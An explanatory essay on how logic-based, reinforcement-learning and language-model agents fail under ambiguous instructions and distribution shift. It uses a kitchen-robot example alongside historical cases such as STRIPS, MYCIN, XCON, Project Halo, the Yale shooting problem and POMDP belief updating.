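# How symbolic, reinforcement-learning and language-model agents fail under ambiguity and distribution shift

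## Three kinds of agent, and what ambiguity and distribution shift mean

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. There are three main kinds. Symbolic agents, also called logic-based agents, came first. They choose actions by search or inference over facts and rules that people wrote down. Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and in the 2010s deep neural networks let them work directly from images. Language-model agents, the most recent kind, use a model pretrained on large amounts of text, which carries out a task by calling tools and reading the results. All three kinds can fail when an instruction is unclear, when the facts are uncertain, or when conditions differ from those they were designed or trained for. How each kind fails depends a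 good deal on how it chooses its actions.

For example, a household robot's owner says "put the cups away" and leaves the room. The counter has some cups on it and a tall glass of a type the robot has never seen. The kitchen has two cupboards, both shut. The left one holds crockery and the right one holds cleaning products.

### How each design chooses an action

The logic-based robot runs a planner. Its designer supplies a description of the starting situation, a description of the goal, and a list of operators. An operator describes one action by the conditions it needs and the effects it has:

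```
put-in(x, c)
  needs:    x is a cup; c is a cupboard; c is open; the gripper holds x
  effects:  x is in c; the gripper is empty
```

Designers usually write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. Before the robot moves, the planner uses the description to search for a plan. It takes the starting situation, works out which operators apply, computes the situation that each would produce, and repeats this until it reaches one that satisfies the goal. Suppose the goal is to put a cup in a closed cupboard, and opening the door needs an empty gripper. If a sequence begins with picking up the cup, the robot can't then open the door, so the search has to set the cup down again or try another order, such as "open the left cupboard, pick up the cup, put it in".

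The description has no entry for the glass, so the search does not include it. The planner returns a valid plan for the cups, the robot carries it out, and the glass stays on the counter. If the goal had mentioned the glass, no operator would have applied to it and the search would have ended without a plan. Whoever turned the owner's sentence into a formal goal decided which cupboards were acceptable. If the goal is "every cup is in a cupboard", either cupboard satisfies it, and the robot uses whichever the search reaches first.

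A reinforcement-learning agent chooses actions using a policy rather than by searching a list of operators. In the standard framework, which Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. After every action, the environment produces a reward, which is a single number. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, the sum of rewards over time, often with later rewards discounted. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts for about 0.35. If the agent cannot observe the full state, the policy works from observations, such as camera images.

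Suppose the training reward was 1 for each cup that ended up in the crockery cupboard, which was on the right in every training kitchen. Once trained, the policy turns camera images into movements without using the reward. In the new kitchen, it smoothly carries the cups to the right and puts them in with the cleaning products.

In the language-model robot, a model writes text and a harness turns that text into action. The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the model's context (the instruction, the descriptions of the available tools, and the results so far), runs any tool call the model writes, adds the result to the context, and calls the model again. In *What makes a harness a harness*, Macedo (2026) says a harness must have four things: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the context; and at least one control that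 works even if the model does not follow its instructions. Others use the word more loosely. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that it has no single agreed definition, and that some writers reserve "scaffold" for what they assemble before the model runs. "Harness" can also mean the software that administers a test to an agent.

The language-model robot calls a tool that lists the objects in the room. The list includes the cups, the glass and two cupboards, but not the cupboards' contents. The model writes a call that places the first cup in one cupboard, continues with the rest, and reports that the cups are away. It could have opened both cupboards or asked before moving any cups.

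The three categories partly overlap. A language model is also a policy in the mathematical sense, since it maps a history of text to a next action, and developers often train language models further with rewards. A program can use a language model to write the planner's goal. To analyze failures, it helps to sort systems by what produces their next action: a search over written operators, a policy trained with rewards from the start, or a pretrained model that writes tool calls.

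### Where the trouble comes from

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, separates ambiguity, where the wording supports several reasonable readings, from missing information, where a requirement of the task goes unstated. The owner's instruction has both problems. "Cups" is ambiguous because it may or may not cover the glass, and the location is missing because the sentence names no cupboard. *AM-Bench* applies the same division to a task's goal, its context (which objects, sources and tools) and its constraints. If the owner does not want anyone to open the right-hand cupboard and never said so, that constraint is missing from the instruction, and a robot can put every cup away and still violate it.

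Underspecification is the general term for both defects, though *LHAW* (2026) uses it only for missing information and treats multiple valid readings as a separate problem. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and the available context together do not determine one course of action. Context can settle where to put things when the wording does not, as with "put the cups away" in a kitchen with only one cupboard. In one robotics test in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), the instruction is to put a Coke in the drawer, but there is a top drawer and a bottom one.

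A reward can be ambiguous too. The designer meant "reward each cup in the crockery cupboard", but in the training kitchens "reward each cup in the right-hand cupboard" would have given rewards on exactly the same occasions, so the training experience fitted both.

Even with a perfectly clear goal, an agent can be uncertain about the state of the world. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) calls uncertainty "aleatoric" when it comes from randomness and "epistemic" when it comes from a lack of knowledge, which more information can reduce. Whether a wet cup slips from a sound grip is, for practical purposes, aleatoric, while uncertainty about what is behind a closed door is epistemic, because opening the door removes it. The classification depends on how much detail is used to describe the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist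 in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which seems random until someone knows the coin's full physical state, when much of the apparent randomness proves to have been a lack of knowledge. Similarly, a robot with a moisture sensor in its gripper might predict some of the slips.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. The robot can ask the owner what she meant and look inside the cupboard to see what is there, but neither will stop a cup from slipping now and then. Sometimes looking also helps clarify what the owner meant. If the robot finds six matching cups behind the left-hand door, it has good reason to think the others belong there.

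Distribution shift is a difference between the situations for which people built or trained an agent and those it meets in use. An input or environment unlike the earlier ones is out-of-distribution. For trained agents, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, make this exact by splitting one step of interaction into factors:

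p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

The symbols stand for the state s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r. A shift occurs when the mechanism behind at least one factor changes. Applied to the kitchen:

- p(s), at the start of an episode: the counter now holds a glass, or the crockery cupboard stands on the left.
- p(o | s): the same counter looks different to the camera under evening light.
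- p(a | s, o): the manufacturer compresses the policy to fit a cheaper chip, and its choices alter slightly.
- p(s′ | s, a): the cupboard has a sliding door, so the pull that used to open it does nothing.
- p(r | s, a, s′): the owner now wants the cups on the drying rack.

On this definition, variation alone is not evidence of a shift. If the cups are in a new spot every evening, the distribution has not shifted as long as the habits that put them there have not changed since training. A shift between training and use is the out-of-distribution case, while a shift during operation makes the environment non-stationary, and the same robot can face both.

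Moving the cupboard from right to left changes which features occur together, but the designer's reward rule, the objects and the way the doors work all stay the same. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (2021) distinguishes attributes that occur together in training but not afterwards from attribute values that never appeared in training. The cupboard's position is an example of the first, and the glass is an example of the second. A system that checks for novelty could detect the glass because it looks new, but it may miss a familiar cupboard on an unfamiliar side.

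Logic-based agents have no training data, so the term "distribution shift" applies to them only loosely. The equivalent is a world that departs from the designer's description, as when an object has no entry or an operator no longer has its stated effect. Language-model agents that use tools are exposed to more kinds of shift. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, list shifts in the user's requests, in the set of tools and what they do, in the form of the results that come back, and in the whole domain at once. They also explain why such shifts can compound. At each step the model acts on the history so far, h = (request, action 1, result 1, action 2, result 2, …), so an early misreading, such as mistaking the glass for a vase, stays in the history and influences every later call.

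### What to ask of a failure

When an agent of any design fails, it helps to ask whether it noticed that something was wrong or unclear, whether it stayed competent, and which goal it pursued.

A machine counts as noticing a problem only if it does something an observer can check: it gives an error message, refuses, asks a question, states an assumption or perhaps changes its plan. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague queries in this way, according to whether the agent asks, states an assumption and proceeds, or shows no sign of having recognised a gap. A failure is silent if the agent carries on without an error, a refusal or a question. This term describes the agent's conduct, whereas "loud" and "quiet" in Kraishan's *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describe faults in a tool. A loud fault produces an error message and a quiet one produces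 a plausible wrong value, and an agent can fail silently after either.

Competence and goal need to be assessed separately because an agent can keep its skills and use them for the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) draw this distinction in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent trained with the correct reward still pursues a different goal in a new situation. The cup-carrying policy is an example, whereas a policy that dropped the cup would have lost its competence. Observers have to infer the goal from behaviour, however. A robot that always turns right may be following the side of the room or the colour of the door there, and an observer would have to move the door to find out which.

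All three robots in the kitchen handled the cups competently and failed silently, but they differed in the goal they pursued. The planner pursued exactly the goal in its description, which left out the glass. The policy pursued a stand-in for the intended goal, and the language-model agent pursued one possible reading of the request.

A success rate, the share of attempts that end as intended, does not show any of this. In a hypothetical test across 100 kitchens, 50 have a glass among the cups that the owner also wants put away, and 50, not necessarily the same ones, have the crockery on the right. The planner's description names the correct cupboard in every kitchen, and the other two robots can handle glasses. The planner fails wherever there is a glass and scores 50%. The policy always chooses the right-hand cupboard and also scores 50%. The language-model agent picks a cupboard at random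 and scores about 50%. To do better, the planner needs an entry for the glass, the policy needs training kitchens with the crockery in different places, and the language-model agent needs to look or ask before it acts.

Repeating the test shows which agent is guessing, but does not distinguish the planner from the policy. Huang and colleagues report both the chance of succeeding at least once in several runs of the same task and the chance of succeeding in every run. Over three runs per kitchen, the random picker succeeds at least once in 87.5% of kitchens on average (1 − 0.5³) and every time in 12.5% (0.5³). The planner and the policy stay at 50% on both measures because each fails in the same kitchens every time.

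A fourth robot that stops to ask which cupboard the owner means would score zero if nobody answered. Kraishan points out that a score for reaching the goal does not distinguish an agent that never detected a problem from one that detected it but could not work around it. Huang and colleagues keep better records by scoring task completion separately from compliance with the task's constraints, and by also logging requests for clarification.

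### The generalisation gap

For reinforcement-learning agents there is a standard measure of how much performance depends on familiar surroundings. The generalisation gap is the average return in the training environments minus the average return in unseen ones:

gap(π) = R(π, training) − R(π, unseen)

Take a reward of 1 per correctly placed cup and ten cups in each kitchen.

| Policy | Training kitchens | Unseen kitchens | Gap |
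|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C (random movements) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Policies A and B do equally well in unseen kitchens, but B's training score is a far better guide to its performance there, which may matter to someone deciding whether to install it. C has the smallest gap but is useless, and Kirk and colleagues warn that a small gap can accompany poor performance. They recommend that researchers look first at performance in the test environments and use the gap as a supplement. The gap can also be near zero because the unseen kitchens happen to be easier, and it means little if cups are scored differently in the two sets of kitchens. A gap of 4 also doesn't show whether policy A dropped the missing cups or put them in the wrong cupboard.

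The measure does not apply directly to the other two designs. A planner has no training environments, so the nearest comparison is between tasks that its description covers and tasks that it does not. Outsiders seldom know what a pretrained language model's training text contained, so they cannot say with confidence which tasks are unseen. They can instead give the agent a task in its original form and again with one thing changed, such as a tool's name, and take the difference between the scores. This measures sensitivity to that change only, and a small difference may only mean that the change was mild.

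## Logic-based agents to the 1980s: when the rules do not cover the case

Many early builders of logic-based agents expected a machine to behave competently once people had written down enough knowledge for it. In 1958 John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that users would improve by telling it new facts instead of reprogramming it. A group at Stanford University pursued the same goal in the 1970s with MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on antibiotics. In *Major Lessons from This Work* (1984), MYCIN's builders explain that they kept its medical rules separate from the program that applied them, so that an expert could change one rule without changing the rest.

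On this view, an agent fails because a fact is missing, and the remedy is to add it. That works if the missing facts are few enough to list and someone notices they are missing. Both conditions are hard to meet, even when describing a single action.

### What the description of an action leaves out

STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971, represents a situation as a list of facts and an action as a change to that list. An operator's conditions, here called preconditions, must be on the list, and its effects are divided into facts to delete and facts to add. Here is a small operator in that style, for a robot that carries a tray from place a to place b:

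```
carry-tray(a, b)
  preconditions:  at(robot, a); at(tray, a)
  delete:         at(robot, a); at(tray, a)
  add:            at(robot, b); at(tray, b)
```

The robot and the tray are at the counter, a cup is standing on the tray, and a jug is on the table. The list therefore contains at(robot, counter), at(tray, counter), at(cup, counter) and at(jug, table). To work out the result of carrying the tray to the table, the planner checks the two preconditions, deletes the first two facts, adds at(robot, table) and at(tray, table), and copies the other two facts unchanged. The new list is right about the jug but wrong about the cup, which moved to the table with the tray. If the next job is to wash the cup, the robot goes back to the counter and tries to pick up a cup that isn't there.

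Copying the other facts was the STRIPS answer to the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had described in 1969. They were working in ordinary logic, where a program may conclude only what follows from its premises. A premise that the tray ends up on the table implies nothing about the jug, so the program can't prove that the jug is still there and finds no plan for pouring from it. The designer can add a premise that carrying the tray leaves the jug in place, but then needs similar premises about the cupboard doors, the lights and so on, and a new set for every other action. With 20 actions and 50 properties, most of which any one action leaves unchanged, that comes to nearly 1,000 premises. STRIPS replaces them with the convention that whatever the operator does not mention stays the same. That convention causes the mistake about the cup. A designer could add an effect that moves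 anything standing on the tray, but would then have to anticipate other side effects, such as the tray dragging a tablecloth caught under its edge.

Preconditions are incomplete in a similar way, and McCarthy called this the qualification problem. The operator above requires only that the robot and the tray be in the same place. In a real kitchen, the tray might be too heavy, stuck to the counter with jam, or held at the other end by a child. If the designer leaves these conditions out, the planner returns a valid plan that fails when the tray doesn't move. Adding them produces a list with no natural end, and the planner must establish every item on it before the robot can act. The planner then finds no plan, because it has no information about whether there is jam under the tray.

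A planner can avoid that second difficulty by assuming that any fact absent from its description is false. Raymond Reiter analysed this closed-world assumption in 1978. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture, McCarthy illustrates it with a database that lists birds and airplanes as things that can fly. Camels are not on the list, so the program concludes that they can't fly, and nobody has to list every flightless thing. Under the same assumption, the planner can conclude that the tray is not stuck, because nothing in its description implies that it is, and so produce a plan.

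The closed-world assumption, that anything not recorded is false, is sound for a list that somebody keeps complete, such as an airline's own timetable, but it fails when a blank means that nobody checked. If a hospital record shows no penicillin allergy because no one asked the patient, the program concludes that there is no allergy. It does not distinguish "false" from "not recorded", so it does not prompt anyone to ask. A later entry can reverse the conclusion, whereas in ordinary deduction, as McCarthy points out, new premises never cancel an old conclusion. But that entry has to be made by someone, and it may come after the patient has had the drug. More flexible forms of default reasoning were already under development.

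### MYCIN at the edge of its knowledge

MYCIN gave advice on blood infections and meningitis, and a physician decided what to do with it. The system did not plan or act itself. It reasoned backwards from a question to the evidence. To find the organism behind a case of meningitis, it collected the rules with conclusions about the cause and treated each of their conditions as a further question. If no rule settled a question, it asked the physician.

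*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (Clancey, 1981) reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation. Rule 543 covers patients with bacterial meningitis who are taking corticosteroids, when the only evidence about the organism is circumstantial. It supports three organisms, most strongly *E. coli*, with a weight of 0.4, where 1 is certainty. To find out about the steroids, MYCIN asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The physician typed "no". One rule turned that answer into "not immunosuppressed", and another turned that into "has not received corticosteroids", both as definite conclusions. Rule 543 therefore did not apply, and MYCIN never asked about steroids directly.

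MYCIN's conclusion depended on what the physician took "compromised host" to mean. If the physician forgot a recent course of steroids and answered "no", the rule would not have applied, and the system would have given no warning. A human consultant might have caught this by thinking about why steroids matter. Clancey observes that an expert can break a rule in an unusual case because he can reason about its justification, and MYCIN's rules did not include justifications.

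Ambiguity of this kind seems to have been rare, mainly because MYCIN asked the questions and physicians replied with single words or stock phrases. Its builders found that the questions narrowed the possible answers so much that ambiguity caused little trouble. When they experimented with free-text descriptions of a patient, their parser missed many of the facts. The drawback of the question format was that a consultation took some 50 or 60 questions and the physician could not volunteer anything.

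Facts outside the program's vocabulary caused more serious trouble. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms, and *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) reports that entering a bacterium not on the list produced the reply "unrecognized response". Someone would have had to add the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease, for example, because researchers came to understand the disease only after MYCIN was finished. The reply was unhelpful but fairly safe, because the physician could see that the program had failed and an expert could see what to add.

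In McCarthy's other example, by contrast, MYCIN's bad advice looked just like its good advice. When told that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera causes rapid fluid loss, and the patient would most likely die of that long before the two weeks were up.

McCarthy traces this to the program's ontology, the set of things that its variables can stand for. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death. Strictly, it did not include patients either, because no variable ever took a patient as its value, although MYCIN asked many questions about the patient under discussion. The physicians who supplied its rules had thought about what each treatment would do to a patient, but the rules recorded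 only their conclusions about which drug to recommend for which findings. MYCIN could not represent a patient who gets worse and dies, so it could not compare the speed of the drug with the speed of the disease. The check that stopped it on the unknown organism did not stop it here, because its vocabulary included the cholera bacterium.

Adding a rule that cholera patients need fluids would fix this example but leave the program just as exposed to the next infection that kills faster than its drug works. A general fix needs some way to represent an illness that advances while a treatment takes effect. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, from the same lecture, McCarthy noted that every formalism he knew described an event by the new situation it produced, as carry-tray does, and he called finding a convenient way to handle concurrent events a major unsolved problem. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal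 and Stefik (1986) likewise found that MYCIN had no model of disease, of health or of how treatment cures. MYCIN's builders did not dispute this. They distinguished three sources of error: missing data, faulty rules and an incomplete set of concepts. They judged the last harder to fix than the others, and admitted that they were always tempted to add more rules before rethinking the concepts.

Adding rules would have been enough to fix some of the silent failures. McCarthy told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and it accepted this. MYCIN's builders describe a rule for inferring that male patients were not pregnant, but apparently no rule connected pregnancy with amniotic fluid. MYCIN already had the necessary concepts, so one more rule would have caught the error.

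McCarthy used the word "brittle" for programs that are difficult to extend beyond their original scope and usually don't recognise their own limitations. His examples show that MYCIN could fail in both ways, but not how often it did, since he was a critic choosing examples to make a point, and cholera was outside the program's field. He granted that a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea. When asked after the lecture whether MYCIN itself needed common sense, he replied that the answer was unclear, because the physician was supposed to supply it. That seems fair for a program with an expert user who reads the advice before acting on it, but it doesn't apply to a robot that carries out its own conclusions.

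### What the evaluation of MYCIN measured

Within its field, MYCIN did very well. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with physicians on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods picked the cases from hospital records, including at least one tuberculous, one fungal, one viral and one bacterial case. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written which, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

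| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases where most raters accepted the treatment (of 10) | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0 or 1 each |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

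A statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the raters judged all ten prescribers equally good (p < 0.01), but it did not show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. MYCIN received 52 acceptable ratings, and the best specialist received 50. The raters also disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the raters prescribed penicillin, but the other four raters marked it unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. MYCIN therefore seems to have performed at about the level of the Stanford specialists on cases like these.

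The study also shows the strengths of explicit rules. Five of the seven treatments that missed a treatable organism were for a single patient with tuberculous meningitis, whose symptoms had lasted a week before admission, a subtle clue to the diagnosis. MYCIN checked for such clues every time. It also tolerated gaps in the record because its rules overlapped. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, a purple rash pointed to the diagnosis, but Yu and colleagues note that MYCIN would have treated for the disease without the rash, based on the patient's age and spinal fluid results. Overlapping rules can make up for a missing observation if other rules lead to the same conclusion, but they cannot make up for a missing concept, because none of the rules can mention it.

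But every patient in the study had meningitis, which MYCIN's rules covered in detail. A program that gave dangerous advice on every disease outside its field would have scored the same 65%. The builders had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards, which might have shown how often physicians consulted it about diseases outside that field, but they retired the knowledge base in 1978 without doing so. McCarthy asked specialists whether it would be right to sell MYCIN to doctors. Some thought so, provided that somebody kept it current with new diseases and drugs. Others thought it was fit only for experiments, because it did not detect when a case was beyond its limitations.

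### Adding more knowledge

Keeping rules current did work where a company controlled the world they described. The Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called R1, later XCON, to check customers' orders for computers and add any missing parts. According to Bobrow and colleagues, it grew from about 750 rules in the 1980 prototype to about 3,500. The company sorted reported problems into wrong component data, wrong configuration knowledge, incomplete configuration knowledge, errors in the order itself, and false alarms. A named person was responsible for each of the first four. By 1986 XCON was configuring over 97% of the orders for one family of machines.

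About 35% of the roughly 2,500 rules that the company added let XCON handle new types of computer. That is nearly 900 rules, more than the whole prototype contained. The effort took over 50 person-years, and maintenance remained expensive, though Bobrow and colleagues judged it well worth the money. XCON had an advantage that few agents share, because it dealt only with a parts catalogue, and the company that changed the catalogue also employed the people who wrote the rules. The company could therefore anticipate each shift.

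In 1987, Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum argued that expert systems were brittle because their knowledge was narrow. People in unfamiliar situations fall back on more general knowledge or draw analogies from distant fields, and they argued that a program could do the same if it knew enough. Lenat had started the Cyc project in 1984 to write down this everyday knowledge by hand. He and Feigenbaum expected that once the knowledge base reached a certain size, the program could learn the rest largely by reading.

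The argument handles the amniotic fluid case well, and perhaps the cholera case, given the right concepts. McCarthy raised a difficulty that more rules alone would not remove. People know that colliding objects often make a noise, and they use this one fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain one they have heard, or to predict that a dog will hear an intruder on the gravel. A MYCIN-style rule holds a fact only as part of one procedure, so each new use would need another rule. A program might therefore have very many rules and still lack an ordinary understanding of their subject. Cyc is a better test of the argument because its language was much richer than MYCIN's.

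In 2002, the company Vulcan began such a test, Project Halo. Vulcan gave three teams four months to encode 70 pages of a college-level chemistry textbook. The teams came from Cycorp, which develops Cyc, from the research institute SRI International, with partners, and from the firm Ontoprise. Vulcan then set a new exam of 100 questions in the style of the Advanced Placement test, which American students take for college credit. Three chemistry professors marked the answers and the explanations separately.

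The teams had two weeks to translate the exam from English into their formal languages, and a committee checked that no translation added or dropped information. As with MYCIN's single-word answers, people had dealt with any ambiguity before the program started to reason.

Most of the markers gave all three systems over 40% for correctness, roughly a 3 on the test's five-point scale and close to the average human score of 2.82. Vulcan had expected worse. Cycorp's knowledge base was about a hundred times the size of the others but brought no measurable advantage. SRI's system did clearly best on the part of the exam that went slightly beyond the textbook pages and required some common sense. This is evidence against the simple form of Lenat and Feigenbaum's claim, but it isn't decisive. Four months was a short time to connect chemistry to the rest of Cyc, and a chemistry exam tests little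 everyday knowledge. Cost was a problem for all three teams, at around $10,000 per page, or some $700,000 for the 70 pages.

The project is unusually informative about failure because the participants agreed on a classification of possible failures in advance and afterwards tried to assign every lost mark to a category. They drew three broad lessons. First, systems made modelling errors: they contained incorrect knowledge, ignored an assumption of the field, or stated something at the wrong level of abstraction. SRI had chemists on its team from the start and appeared to benefit from their help. Second, the systems explained their answers poorly. Some of Cycorp's justifications ran to more than 16 pages, and the markers complained that the chemistry was hard to find among trivial steps. Third, richer languages tend to make reasoning slower, and nobody could yet predict by how much.

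Some questions defeated all three systems. One asked for the pH of a very dilute solution of phenol, a very weak acid, and whether the value was acceptable. The usual shortcut takes the acid constant K = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the concentration C = 10⁻⁵ and gives

[H⁺] ≈ √(K · C) ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁸, so pH ≈ 7.4

A pH above 7 means the solution is alkaline, which is impossible for an acid in pure water. The shortcut formula assumes that nearly all the hydrogen ions come from the acid. Here most of them come from the water, and a calculation that includes them gives a pH just under 7. This is another example of the qualification problem, because the formula's assumption almost always holds, and a program that doesn't check it gets a precise but impossible number. To answer the question, a system had to recognise that its normal method had failed and explain why. The project's participants concluded that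 the systems could not reason about their own procedures in this way.

Another question was how the 3 in HNO₃ differs from a 3 written in front of the formula. The subscript counts oxygen atoms within a molecule, while the number in front counts molecules. All three systems contained the knowledge needed to work this out, but they lacked a method for comparing two things and reporting how they differ.

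## From the 1980s: giving logic-based agents defaults, probabilities and replanning

The closed-world assumption gave programs a single default, that anything missing from the description is false. By 1980 researchers had published several logics that let a designer write more specific defaults, such as "birds fly unless something suggests otherwise". A program using this default concludes that a particular bird flies, but withdraws the conclusion if it learns that the bird is a penguin. Logicians call such systems non-monotonic, because a new premise can cancel an old conclusion.

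Defaults seemed ideal for the frame problem. A single default, that facts persist unless something changes them, could replace the separate premises for every property that an action leaves alone. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, found that this default did not lead to the expected conclusions in a very short story with an obvious ending. Their example became famous as the Yale shooting problem, after the university where they worked.

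### The Yale shooting problem

A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots the person. In words, the premises are:

1. The person is alive at the start.
2. Whenever someone loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. Whenever someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. A fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event.

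"Abnormal" marks an exception to persistence. Circumscription, McCarthy's version of default reasoning, minimizes these exceptions. It rules out a story if another story satisfies the premises with at least one of those abnormalities removed and none added.

Most people reason forwards. Nothing suggests that loading the gun affects whether the person is alive, or that waiting unloads it, so the gun is still loaded when the shot comes and the person dies. But the premises also allow reasoning backwards from the assumption that the person survives. By premise 3, the gun was then not loaded at the time of the shot. Since it was loaded before the wait, it must have become unloaded during the wait.

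| Story | After loading | After waiting | After the shot | Only abnormality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | "alive" at the shot |
| Unintended | alive, loaded | alive, unloaded | alive | "loaded" during the wait |

A story with no abnormality is impossible, since the gun would then stay loaded and premise 3 would require an abnormality at the shot. Each of the two stories has exactly one abnormality, so both are minimal. A conclusion follows only if it holds in both stories. It therefore follows that the person is alive up to the shot, but not whether the person is alive afterwards.

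A robot that relied on this logic could not prove that ordinary plans work. "Fill the kettle, wait, pour" has the same structure, and the logic cannot rule out that the kettle empties itself during the wait. Reiter instead viewed default reasoning as committing to one consistent story until new information contradicts it. A program that did this would reach a conclusion, but the logic would not stop it from choosing the wrong story. Hanks and McDermott showed that the same two stories arise in Reiter's logic and in McDermott's own.

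The paper drew many replies. Yoav Shoham proposed making the assumptions of normality in order of time, so that exceptions come as late as possible. The gun then stays loaded, because an exception during the wait would come before the one at the shot. Vladimir Lifschitz extended circumscription so that a designer could specify such an ordering. Hanks and McDermott objected that the conclusions now depended entirely on the ordering, which someone had to justify separately for each kind of problem. Shoham's rule also gives odd explanations. In an example from Henry Kautz, a driver parks a car and later finds it gone, and the rule implies that the thief took it just before the driver returned.

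Baker and Ginsberg's *Temporal Projection and Explanation* started from the idea that abnormality should not depend on how a situation came about. Just after the loading, the person is alive and the gun is loaded, so a shot fired at that moment would already be an exception. If the exception belongs to that combination of facts rather than to a moment in the story, the intended story adds no further exception, while the unintended one adds a gun that unloads itself and so is no longer minimal. In 1991 Reiter showed that ordinary logic is often enough if the designer lists, for each fact, every action that can make it true or false.

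With these solutions, the designer no longer has to list everything that an action leaves unchanged. They don't account for side effects the designer overlooked, so a program may still infer, as STRIPS did, that the cup stays behind when its tray moves.

### Planning for several possible situations

A default commits the agent to the usual case, but an agent can also plan for several cases at once. Suppose a robot has to leave a dishwasher switched off but doesn't know whether it is running. If the machine has an "off" button, pressing it is a conformant plan, which is a plan that succeeds from every possible starting situation without any observation. If the machine has only one button, which toggles it on and off, no conformant plan exists. The robot then needs a contingent plan, which branches on what it observes. For example, it can look at the machine's lamp and press the button only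 if the lamp is lit. *Probabilistic Planning with Constraint Satisfaction techniques* (Hyafil, 2003) defines probabilistic versions of both problems, in which the agent can observe nothing in the conformant case and everything in the contingent one.

Either kind of plan keeps an agent from acting on an unchecked assumption, so long as the designer has listed the alternatives. But these plans are hard to produce. A contingent plan with ten yes-or-no observations can have 1,024 branches. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux that used a robotic rover as its motivating case, called conformant planning difficult and limited, and conditional planning very difficult. In *GPT Meets PSR*, Bonet and Thiébaux tried a general-purpose planner on restoring power after a fault in a supply network, and found this far harder to model and solve than the artificial problems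 researchers usually used.

Requiring a plan to succeed in every case can also rule out sensible plans. *An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) requires only that a plan's probability of success meet a threshold, given probabilities for the possible starting situations and for the effects of actions. *Probabilistic Planning via Heuristic Forward Search and Weighted Model Counting* (Domshlak and Hoffmann, 2007) adapts a fast conformant planner to use such probabilities.

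The most general model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning, but the agent never sees the state directly. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state. After action a and observation o, it computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = p(o | s′) · Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / p(o | b, a)

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, the factor p(o | s′) gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

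In the kitchen with two shut cupboards, suppose that the crockery is equally likely to be in either and that a sensor indicates the correct one 80% of the time. Taking a reading moves nothing, so the sum leaves the belief as it was. If the first reading is "left", the probability of "left" becomes

0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.80

and a second reading of "left" raises it to

0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

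The second step assumes that the readings err independently. If a smear on the lens caused the first error, it will probably cause the second as well, so 0.94 is too high.

A POMDP also gives the agent a reason to look before it acts. Suppose that using the wrong cupboard carries a penalty of 10 and taking a reading carries a penalty of 1. Guessing has an average penalty of 5. Taking one reading and following it has an average penalty of 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so the robot should look first. An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to ask its owner a question, if the designer includes asking among the actions.

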